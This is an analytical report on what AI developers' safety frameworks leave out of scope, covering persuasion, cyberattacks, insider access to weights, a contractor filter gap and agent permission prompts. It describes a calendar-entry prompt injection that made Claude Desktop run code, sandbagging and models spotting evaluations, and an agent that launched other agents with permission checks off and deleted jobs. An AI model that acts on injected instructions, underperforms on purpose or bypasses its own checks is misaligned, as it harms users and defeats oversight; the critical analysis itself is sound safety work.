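The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card (a short system card). A company with careful reasons for an exclusion would score zero if it hadn't published them. SaferAI checked whether a process was present, not how well it works. Reasonable people could also disagree about whether a passage deserves 10% or 25%. The notes on Google DeepMind appear to contain a mistake, since they list persuasion as excluded but quote the company's threshold for harmful manipulation.

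Frameworks also change quickly. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026 and had issued four more versions by July 8, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February rewrite dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and all references to cyber operations, without explaining why. They suggest that Anthropic may now consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

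Cyber operations had never been a full category, but in version 2.2 Anthropic at least explained why, saying that stricter protections might prove unnecessary if defenders could use the same abilities. The rewrite excluded cyber operations almost without saying so.

### Harmful persuasion

An AI that is very good at changing people's minds could help run a propaganda campaign or talk people out of their savings. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. When it revised the framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion and chose to handle the risk through its Model Spec (a description of how its models should behave), its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

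OpenAI said where the risk of persuasion would go, which is more than most companies do, but it was less clear about why. It tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, net new (meaning that AI adds to it), and either instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion probably fails the last criterion, because propaganda takes time to work and people can change their minds back. The harm may not always be reversible, though, since an election can't easily be rerun.

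When a company tracks a risk under its framework, it sets a level of capability at which it must add safeguards. The replacements set no level of persuasive ability that would delay a release. The Model Spec covers how a model behaves, and usage rules and investigations cover what people do with it. None of them requires OpenAI to find out before a release whether the new model is much more persuasive than the last one.

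Google DeepMind decided to track the risk of manipulation. A model reaches its threshold, as SaferAI quotes it, if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and so cause severe harm. The commitment is modest because Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and doesn't define "severe". It also classes manipulation as misuse, which implies someone using the model to manipulate others. A chatbot that drew a vulnerable customer deeper into a delusion, without anyone intending it, might not count.

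Anthropic excluded persuasion from version 2.2 of its policy, saying it was not yet well enough understood. SaferAI replied that this was a reason to do more risk modeling. G42 listed manipulation as a possible addition and said it might expand its list in response to developments such as near misses, expert advice and changes in industry standards. Amazon and xAI left persuasion out without giving a reason. Whatever a company decides, the risk falls on the person being persuaded, who may never have used the model.

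### Harm by people and harm by models

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 covers harm that comes largely from the model's own actions, for instance if Claude tampered with safety research at a company that used it. It leaves out threats in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role.

This gap makes more sense alongside Anthropic's other documents, though it looks enormous on its own. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company's scaling policy had until then taken effect mainly because of concerns about human misuse. The sabotage reports were meant to address the risk of sabotage by the models themselves.

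The two halves don't make a whole, though. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, assesses the entire company, including models that only its staff use. It rates four threats:

- sabotage by AI models: very low but not negligible
- automated research that speeds up dangerously: very low
- known kinds of chemical and biological weapons: very low but not negligible
- new kinds of chemical and biological weapons: low, with substantial uncertainty

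Anthropic therefore assesses the risk that someone will use Claude to make a biological weapon. But neither document covers the harm if someone uses Claude to break into a hospital's computers. For other concerns, Anthropic points to its research and its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers. A rule against hacking is useful, but it can't replace an estimate of how often people will break it and how much damage they will do.

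Most of the report's exclusions follow from its definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that closed a city's hospitals for a week would probably not qualify.

It is also hard to separate harm by people from harm by models when both are involved. If an outsider poisons Claude's training data so that a later version commits sabotage, the model does the damage but a person planned it. In the sabotage report, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot definitively rule out such poisoning, although a person's intentional action is arguably central to it. Harm by an AI agent that an employee secretly directs is equally hard to classify.

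Anthropic published its next company-wide report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment (roughly, an AI acting on aims its developers would reject) from very low to low. The report has three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the list is not exhaustive.

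Cyberattacks are the obvious omission. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that they are left out, but accepts that there is an argument that such attacks aren't catastrophic enough by themselves. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that cyberattacks have no chapter, rating or threshold in Anthropic's report, yet are the "single heaviest driver of change" in it. They affect the misalignment rating, the security of the model weights and the lists of incidents, partly because of a British government test of models without their usual safeguards. Anthropic had left cyberattacks off its list of threats, but had to take them into account to rate misalignment, which is on the list.

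Anthropic's assessments also seem to have stopped covering honest mistakes. In February, Anthropic counted sabotage that resulted from innocent errors in high-stakes situations, but according to thezvi, the August report explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. This could matter a good deal, because thezvi attributes most of the harm in a recent series of failures at OpenAI to side effects that no AI was aiming for.

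### What a system card covers

A system card has a narrower scope than a company-wide report. Anthropic publishes one each time it releases a model, so a model it never releases may not get one. The August report describes "Model 2", an internal model somewhat more capable than any Anthropic had released. The company has no plans to release it, and someone who read only system cards wouldn't know it existed. Williams and Freund point out that even the risk reports include internal models only when Anthropic decides they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

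Test results also depend on which version of a model was tested. Anthropic published a single system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model in two configurations. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Tests of Mythos 5 show what the model can do, while tests of Fable 5 show what an ordinary customer can get it to do. If the electronics shop rents Fable 5, it needs both results, because a customer who gets past the safeguards will be using something closer to Mythos 5.

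The February report has separate sections on two other modified versions, one of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests and one of Claude Sonnet 4.5 called Claude Gov. Anthropic acknowledges that it knows less about how other companies use its models in their products. This limit is sensible, since the developer cannot test the shop's link to order records before the shop builds it, but it means that the system card is not evidence that the shop's chatbot is safe.

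The results of a test in a system card don't always oblige the company to act. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, covers cybersecurity skills as well as the risks in Anthropic's scaling policy. Readers learn what the model can do, but the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so no score on the cybersecurity tests would trigger a commitment under it.

SaferAI kept system cards out of its study because their depth varies even between models from the same company. However, three of its criteria allow a comparison of what the largest developers promise in their frameworks about testing and disclosure:

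| Promise | Anthropic (version 2.2) | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests draw out as much from the model as likely attackers could | 75% | 90% | 50% |
| Tests allow for later improvements to the model | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| The company shares the results | 90% | 75% | 50% |

All three score lowest, or tie for their lowest score, on later improvements. This gap is significant because customers often add tools to a model or train it further after the developer has finished testing.

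### How a safety case records its assumptions

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, because safeguards would stop it, or because it is unlikely to attempt harm. The *Sabotage Risk Report* makes all three arguments. Two of its four main claims depend on limits to what Opus 4.6 can do. One is that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from its testers. The other is that it has limited ability to reason without leaving readable traces or to carry out long, complex plans, which would make ambitious harm very difficult with safeguards in place.

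Anthropic is unusually clear about what some of its reasoning assumes. For example, it argues that Opus 4.6 probably has no dangerous goals because earlier models showed no sign of them. It states that this argument "relies crucially" on three conditions:

- Anthropic has experience of deploying a model with similar training.
- That earlier model was not dramatically less capable.
- The earlier model gave no significant warning signs, although people were looking for them.

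It adds that the argument cannot show that all future models will be safe.

Because the conditions are written down, readers can tell when they stop holding. The second condition soon became less certain to hold. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a "striking leap" in many test scores over Opus 4.6. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous models. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security that it would consider unacceptable for more capable models.

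Other assumptions are harder to check. Anthropic assumes that its training doesn't reward models for seeking power, because the training tasks are too narrow. It admits it has no satisfactory definition of "narrow". Instead, it asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate every training environment from 0 to 100 for this danger. The rating failed to run on a small minority of environments, and none of the others scored above 18. This is a real attempt to test the assumption, but the rater was an earlier Claude model, so the result depends on how strong the case is for trusting Claude.

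Any argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability has a similar problem. A model that does badly on a dangerous task may be unable to do it, or it may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To rule out sandbagging, the developer needs evidence that the model can't or won't deceive its testers. If that evidence comes from similar tests, the reasoning starts to become circular, like the two contracts in which the shop and the developer each relied on the other.

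Anthropic addresses this more directly in its August report. It first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act or reason without detection. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. He accepts that the claim is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from evaluations, and a model with such capabilities might recognize that it was being evaluated.

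Anthropic also allowed for being wrong. Its claims together imply that the risk from misalignment is very low, but it rated the risk as low rather than very low because it was uncertain. In the equation for scoped claims, this adds some risk for the branch in which its assumptions fail. Anthropic didn't put a number on that branch, but most documents leave it out.

Another claim is that the threat modeling is sufficient. Anthropic considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could do catastrophic harm, such as poisoning the training data of its successors. The overall rating depends on the assumption that this list omits nothing important, which thezvi rejects. He argues that dealing with eight dangers you have thought of is little evidence that you can deal with one you haven't, because you chose your defenses with those eight in mind. It would be more convincing to draw up the defenses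 first and then test them against dangers that someone else had chosen.

AI companies' safety frameworks rarely set out the assumptions behind their plans for keeping advanced models safe. When SaferAI scored companies on whether they do this, Google DeepMind got 50%, Meta got 25%, and no other company got more than 10%.

### The case for narrow documents

Companies have some good reasons for keeping these documents narrow. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on its most important measures against the risks it considers most serious, and handles legal requirements in separate documents. The August report is already 186 pages long. SaferAI made the same trade-off when it left system cards out of its study, saying it was putting rigor ahead of scope.

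Including a risk can also create bad incentives. Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause in development, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Williams and Freund describe this problem and conclude that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. A long list of risks with weak promises might well protect people less than a short list the company takes seriously.

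The focus on catastrophes is harder to assess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 10 million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year. If the same model also contributes to 200 cyberattacks a year that kill five people each, those attacks also cause 1,000 deaths a year. A policy limited to catastrophes covers only the disaster. One reason to treat the disaster as worse is that society can learn from early cyberattacks and prevent later ones, but may have no chance to recover from the disaster. This justifies giving catastrophes priority, but not leaving the deaths from cyberattacks unestimated.

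Difficulty of measurement is a weaker reason to exclude a risk. OpenAI and G42 both prefer risks they can measure, and a threshold nobody can test is of little use. But companies tend to develop tests for the risks they track, so an excluded risk that is hard to measure may stay that way. A risk that hasn't been measured could also be any size.

### Whole kinds of harm and the five questions

The exclusion of human misuse from the *Sabotage Risk Report* does well on most of the five questions, and does badly only for misuse that no report covers. Anthropic states the exclusion plainly, and readers can check how the work is divided by looking at the company's other reports. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic does the excluded work itself and is well placed to do so. It plans to publish a new risk report every three to six months, which would give it regular chances to reconsider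 the exclusion. Outsiders have also examined parts of the reasoning. METR, an evaluation group, drew on its earlier access to five passages missing from a public version for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

Putting a risk in scope does not guarantee protection from it. Biological weapons have been central to Anthropic's policy throughout, but the company ran 133 million contractor chats with the relevant filters off.

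OpenAI stated that it was excluding persuasion and named other rules and teams to handle the risk, and those teams have the means to act against propaganda campaigns. But its reason for the exclusion is hard to check, and nothing in the new arrangements requires it to test how persuasive each model is. Persuading people also takes far less skill and equipment than making a biological weapon, so OpenAI has excluded the easier way to cause harm. G42 better explains what would make it reconsider an exclusion, because its list of triggers is specific enough for an outsider to notice if one occurs.

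Anthropic's exclusion of cyberattacks is the least satisfactory as documented. The company gave no reason when it removed them from its policy, and the risk falls on hospitals, businesses and their customers, most of whom never agreed to it. Cyberattacks are also much more common than attacks with biological weapons, so excluding them is justified only if they are less severe.

Anthropic takes more precautions against cyberattacks than its policy lists. It tests its models' hacking skills, blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks in Fable 5 and restricts access to Mythos 5. But the policy sets no cyber threshold that would require these measures, so Anthropic could relax them without crossing one. The August report contains a reason to reconsider the exclusion, since cyberattacks figured in the misalignment rating and, according to rud.is, drove more of the report's changes than anything else.

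## Employees and contractors with access to models

A developer can block dangerous requests in its product, but its filters do nothing against someone who has copied the model and runs it elsewhere. Some staff need access to the model's weights to do their jobs. Many more people, including contractors, may use a model with fewer safeguards than customers get. An insider is someone who could use such authorized access to cause harm. People disagree about who counts as an insider, and in Anthropic's case the definition used changes the size of an exclusion by a factor of 20 or more.

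### What Anthropic changed in May 2025

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, includes a security standard meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, this standard required the company to be "highly protected" against most attackers. It covered activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, "internal employees" and state programs that attack many targets at once. It left out about ten groups with resources similar to a state's, as well as state programs that specifically target Anthropic.

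A footnote divided "internal employees" by their access to "systems that process model weights". *Basic* insiders have no access, permanent or temporary. *Sophisticated* insiders have access or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders, but put sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state out of scope.

The labels "basic" and "sophisticated" are misleading because they depend on an insider's access, not their skill. A skilled hacker in the sales department is a basic insider, while a new engineer with no idea how to steal anything is a sophisticated one if they can ask for an hour's access. ASL-3 left out the employees best placed to take the weights, but someone who read the main list and skipped the footnote would think it covered every employee.

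Until that day, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) calls the new version "a minor revision".

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. A model required ASL-3 security if it could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. For weapons, the company argued that the danger comes from many people using a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past a model's defenses, was more likely to lead to this than theft, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to the risk. For automated research, it argued that the main danger is an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't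 require theft.

The first argument has some merit. A jailbreak posted online is available to everyone at once, while a thief needs expensive hardware to run stolen weights. But a single employee who put the weights online would give the unguarded model to anyone with the hardware, and Anthropic couldn't take it back, whereas it can patch a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published the same month, explains that stolen weights could give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" on which the company's weapons scenarios depend.

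The second argument leaves out rivals. A less careful developer could steal a model that can do a researcher's work and use it to speed up its own progress. Unlike an AI committing sabotage, that developer would need to steal the weights.

### The timing and the effect

The change drew criticism because it came about a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that its ASL-3 protections were in place. Anthropic had little reason to lower the standard just then if it already met the old one, and it may have been about to break its own policy if it didn't.

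The suspicion is fair, but the dates don't prove it. The policy allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, so Anthropic could have met the old standard with temporary arrangements that it didn't want to keep. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, but they could see that the standard had changed, because Anthropic publishes old versions of the policy and marks the differences.

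Another objection concerns criminal gangs, which were still in scope. They often get into a company by hijacking an employee's account. If that employee can reach the weights, the gang's activity will look much like a dishonest employee's. It is hard to see how a company could be highly protected against the gang but not against the employee.

Some of Anthropic's controls work against both. Its ASL-3 report describes two-party control, in which an employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. To illustrate with invented numbers, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second. At 100 kilobytes a second, it would take nearly four months, which gives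 the company far more time to notice.

Anthropic called these limits preliminary and said it still had to resolve exceptions to its controls and ways to bypass them. The excluded insiders faced real obstacles, but the revision removed the requirement to show that those obstacles were good enough.

### Whether a cloud company's staff are insiders

Claude also runs in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all build their own AI models. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025), who runs the forum LessWrong, asked how the policy applied to these companies' staff. The policy's scope included corporate espionage teams. A team at one of these companies, with a senior executive's backing, could get physical access to the machines and, Habryka believed, copy the weights. He concluded that either Anthropic was failing to protect against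 an attacker it had named, or the insider exclusion covered the cloud companies' staff. He thought the second reading was a stretch, and everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud companies. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May revision dealt with his concern. Another Anthropic employee said outright that the scenario was out of scope. The employee had looked up "insider risk" and found a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support the broader reading.

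The employee also said the category was broad because people with authorized access are hard to defend against for many of the same reasons, whoever employs them, and because a company already has its own motives for keeping that group small and vetted. At the models' current level of ability, the employee worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and doubted that executives at these companies would order a theft.

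Habryka estimated that the broad reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, while the people he had consulted had imagined 50 to 100. The employee disputed Habryka's estimate, saying that most of the excluded people would be Anthropic's own staff and that thousands of people at its partners did not have authorized access to the weights.

By then the argument had moved on to the footnote's phrase "systems that process model weights". A technician with a key to the server room arguably has access to those systems. The employee had thought the phrase meant permission to access the weights themselves, and even after asking around didn't know why the footnote was worded differently.

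Both readings cause trouble for Anthropic. If a sophisticated insider is anyone with access to the machines, the exclusion covers thousands of people, many of whom work for competitors. If it is only someone with permission to handle the weights, the exclusion covers far fewer people, but the technicians are then in scope, and Anthropic has promised to be highly protected against them.

The risk of theft grows with the number of people excluded. Suppose each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is about 0.7% among 75 people and about 22% among 2,500. This comparison exaggerates the difference in risk, because a technician with physical access to a server would find it much harder to extract a model than an engineer with permission to use it. But someone deciding whether to accept the exclusion would still want to know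 whether it covers closer to 75 people or 2,500.

Habryka didn't think Anthropic was being especially reckless. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within a year, and compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. He had long considered Anthropic's security promises too ambitious, and mostly wanted the company to define "insider" or choose another word. The employee agreed to push for a clarification.

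According to Anthropic's ASL-3 report, the company requires the partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including "insider threat protections" and approval for access. This makes the partners responsible for guarding against insiders among their own staff. The arrangement is sensible when the threat is a dishonest technician, since a partner such as Amazon can supervise its own data centers better than Anthropic can. It doesn't help if the partner's executives order the theft of a model.

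### What the later documents cover

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends much stronger protections that would keep even a malicious insider with the highest level of access from getting significant help in causing a catastrophe. The necessary controls would apply to employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic says it can't commit to this recommendation unilaterally.

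Anthropic's plan for that stage is to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for, among other things, suspicious behavior by insiders, a term that explicitly includes AI systems here. The policy also refers to "malicious employees and other insiders", which suggests a wider group than Anthropic's staff, but it doesn't specify whether that group includes cloud technicians.

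According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still left sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who use new chains of software flaws. In 2025 the company had said that the risks didn't warrant such protection. It now says more bluntly that no leading AI developer, including Anthropic, can provide it. This is a stronger reason to leave these attackers out of its promises, but it is also more worrying for readers.

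Anthropic also expects stealing model weights to become more attractive as it verifies customers more strictly and makes it harder for rivals to train their own models on Claude's answers. Making jailbreaks harder has the same effect. Anthropic justified the 2025 exclusion partly by arguing that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft, but every improvement to its filters makes that less true if bribing an insider remains as easy as before.

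The August report lists ten security controls, including two-party approval and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which, so an outside reader can't tell how well any particular control works.

RAND, a research organization, defines its own security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Anthropic listed among the guidance it would follow where appropriate. A commenter on Habryka's post quoted RAND's statement that a key goal of its third level, SL3, is to reduce insider threats ("e.g., company employees"). SL3 is easy to confuse with ASL-3, which leaves out the insiders with the most access. RAND's wording doesn't settle the argument about cloud staff. One comment took "e.g." to imply that other people count too, while another noted that RAND mentions only employees almost everywhere else.

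| Document | Treatment of insiders |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version 2.1, March 2025 | Excludes only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state |
| Anthropic's version 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes anyone who has or can request access to systems that process weights, and anyone compromised by a state |
| RAND's SL3 | Makes reducing insider threats a key goal |
| Anthropic's version 3.4, July 2026 | Recommends controls on everyone up to the CEO once models can automate AI research |
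| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Excludes sophisticated insiders |

In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons or could automate AI research.

### Fifty thousand people without filters

Contractors on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, who talk to a model and judge its answers so that the company can improve it, were using Claude without its filters against biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the filters did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. People were arguing at the time about who could steal Claude's weights, a much smaller group.

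The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the filters and the system that recorded what they would have caught. Nobody reviewing flagged conversations could have noticed the problem, because this traffic produced no flags.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admitted that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than rating a fixed set of answers. According to a footnote in the August report, someone who wanted to build a weapon could probably have got a job at one of the vendors as a red-teamer, who tries to get harmful answers out of a model.

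To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search what the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62, plus 30 red-teaming conversations picked at random. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk, partly because most conversations were short.

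That conclusion is probably right, but the check was weakest against the risk Anthropic itself described in a footnote. If a would-be attacker had taken a red-teaming job, their conversations would be among the 378. If five of those were malicious and staff drew their sample of 30 from that group, they would have about a 66% chance of missing all five.

Short conversations also don't rule out a larger project. Each contractor had about 2,660 exchanges on average, so somebody could have spread one over many short sessions. Elsewhere in the August report, as rud.is recounts, Anthropic says it wants to keep customers' data for 30 days because a weapons project may not produce any single request that looks harmful. A search that judges conversations one at a time could miss such a project.

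Anthropic's May 2025 report did not mention this gap and described the filters as "consistent across environments". It allowed exemptions for organizations whose legitimacy, security and compliance record Anthropic had checked, with continued monitoring. The contractors got an exemption without these checks. In August 2026, in a passage quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic therefore raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, and said it now thought other similar problems were more likely to exist.

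Anthropic's May 2025 policy revision excluded insiders who might steal model weights, because Anthropic thought the greater danger was large numbers of people using unguarded models. That reasoning is awkward because Anthropic began giving tens of thousands of people access to models without filters that same month. These people didn't have to steal anything to use an unguarded model, though unlike a thief they couldn't retrain it or take a copy, and Anthropic could still search their transcripts.

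### A stolen key and an unlogged employee

Contractors also reached models that Anthropic had not assigned to them. In April 2026, after an outside tip, the company confirmed that a few people at data-labeling vendors had used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. According to The Next Web, the route had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters.

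Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors got no weights or customer data. They seem to be basic insiders under version 2.2 of the policy, since they could use models but had no apparent access to the systems that process weights. But the policy distinguished between types of insiders only for weight theft, and these contractors got what they wanted without stealing weights.

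An employee can also cause trouble without meaning to, particularly when AI agents do the work. rud.is describes a case from the August report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use or covering it with automated monitoring. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. The problem was discovered when one of those agents deleted a large number of computing jobs.

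Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without records. It has added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of the sensitive computers. Under two-party control, a dishonest employee must fool or recruit a colleague before accessing the weights, but an employee whom nobody is monitoring can recruit any number of agents.

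### Judging the insider exclusion and the contractor gap

The exclusion of sophisticated insiders gets mixed results on the five questions, and it was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. Anthropic stated the exclusion and gave reasons that outsiders could dispute. But it put the exclusion in a footnote and didn't define the main word, so careful readers' estimates of how many people it covered differed by thousands.

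Anthropic is well placed to guard against its own staff, and it uses two-party control to do so. Guarding against the cloud companies' staff is harder, because Anthropic depends on those companies to supervise them. In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned to have experts simulate insider attacks. After the May 2025 revision, it no longer had to show that its defenses would withstand an insider with access to the weights. If a stolen model helped someone make a weapon, most of the harm would fall on people with no connection to any of these companies.

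The best argument for the exclusion was that jailbreaking a model was easier than stealing one. But Anthropic had found that universal jailbreaks already took experts significant effort, and it has since made other routes harder too. Originally, more capable models would have required a higher security standard, which gave Anthropic a clear trigger for reviewing the exclusion. Under version 3.4, the stricter treatment of insiders is a recommendation to the industry, so Anthropic would not have to include them even if a model crossed the threshold.

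The contractor gap fails on all five questions. Anthropic didn't state it, and relied on vendors who in many cases couldn't do the necessary vetting. The setting that created the gap also turned off the means to detect it. Getting hired by a vendor was probably much easier than defeating filters that had troubled expert red-teamers. Nobody had set a trigger for reviewing the gap because nobody had recorded it.

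An outside reviewer might find similar gaps. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees parts of the policy, can request an external review of the company's risk reports. thezvi notes that the Trust didn't request one for the August report, and thinks it should next time.

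## Users asked to approve what an AI agent does

The safety of an AI agent (a model that uses tools to act on a computer or online) often depends on the user spotting a dangerous command before it runs. Anthropic can vet its own staff and drop a careless vendor, but it can't vet its users. A threat model that assumes users will catch dangerous commands can leave out many attacks on the grounds that the user approved them.

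### How a click becomes permission

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer builds a program that finds requests in that text, such as a request to delete a file, and carries them out. The program normally runs under the user's account and can access whatever the user can. When it deletes a file, the computer can't distinguish this from the user deleting it.

A permission prompt makes the program wait for the user to read a proposed command and allow or refuse it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, asked by default before running commands or modifying files. Users could approve types of command in advance, or turn the prompts off with a setting whose name begins with "dangerously".

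An approval prompt lets a careful user stop a mistake, but it also changes who looks responsible if one happens. If an agent wipes a database without asking, people will blame the product. If the user clicked "allow" first, the developer can answer that the user authorized it, and its terms of service may also state this. The log will record the same click whether the user studied the command or never read it.

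### A calendar entry that runs code

Claude Desktop is Anthropic's app for personal computers. Users can add extensions from Anthropic's marketplace that, for example, connect Claude to a calendar or let it run commands. Installing one takes a click, as with a browser add-on. Unlike browser add-ons, which run in a sandbox, these extensions run with the user's full rights and can read any file or saved password.

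In February 2026, *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, from the browser security company LayerX, described an attack that started with a calendar entry. LayerX researchers created an event called "Task Management" containing instructions to download and run some code. When they asked Claude to check their latest events and "then take care of it for me", Claude passed the instructions to an extension that can run commands, and the code ran. An attacker who got such an event into someone's calendar could take over their computer.

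LayerX counted more than 10,000 active users and 50 affected extensions, and scored the flaw 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. Michael Bell, who runs the security company Suzu Labs, said in Expert Insights' *Claude Desktop Extensions Expose Over 10,000 Users To RCE Vulnerability* that the score "needs context" because the attack requires a specific combination of extensions. The 10,000 users might be exposed, but Underhill (2026), in *10K Claude Desktop Users Exposed by Zero-Click Vulnerability*, reported no public evidence that attackers were using the flaw.

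LayerX argues that the fault lies in how Claude combines extensions. Calendars contain text from other people, and nothing in the app stopped Claude from passing that text to an extension that runs code. LayerX saw no legitimate reason for this to happen unless the user had given informed consent at least once. A user may have agreed to each extension without considering what the extensions could do together. Ten extensions require ten decisions from the user but form 45 pairs, and Claude chooses which ones to combine.

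Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. It described the system that connects Claude to these tools as a local development tool that works within the user's own environment, where users choose which tools to run and what access to grant them. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the victim has intentionally installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts, and advised users to be as careful with them as with any third-party software.

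This argument is serious because a tool that runs commands is supposed to be powerful, and Anthropic can't know which combinations a programmer needs. Some people want an agent to read a stranger's bug report, then change code and run it. If Anthropic stopped all outside text from reaching tools that run commands, it would also block this use.

The comparison with third-party software is less convincing. An ordinary calendar program doesn't run code because a stranger wrote instructions in an invitation. The user chose the extensions, but Anthropic built both the model that interpreted "take care of it" and the app that let the model act on that interpretation. LayerX stressed that no confirmation prompt appeared, which is consistent with Anthropic's account if the user had turned the prompts off earlier. But a user who turns off prompts hasn't necessarily agreed to let strangers direct the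 tool.

Roy Paz, who led the research at LayerX, called for a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who secures each layer of an AI tool. Without one, a risk can easily end up with no one addressing it. Anthropic leaves users to decide which extensions to combine, but users may assume that anything in Anthropic's marketplace is safe to combine.

When LayerX published its report, Anthropic had decided not to fix the flaw. But the threat model for Claude Code's automated checks includes instructions planted in files, web pages or tool output, and a calendar entry that Claude reads through an extension is much the same. Anthropic also fixed a later flaw in Claude Desktop. Oasis Security's *PromptFiction* describes how a link could open the app and make it act on instructions inside the link. The app now shows the instructions and waits for the user to press send.

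### The extension flaws that Anthropic fixed

Seven months before LayerX's report, researchers at Koi Security had found that text on a malicious website could also make Claude Desktop run code. The problem was in three extensions that connected Claude to Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes and had more than 350,000 downloads between them. All three had an old type of bug called command injection. They pasted text into a command without checking whether the text contained commands of its own.

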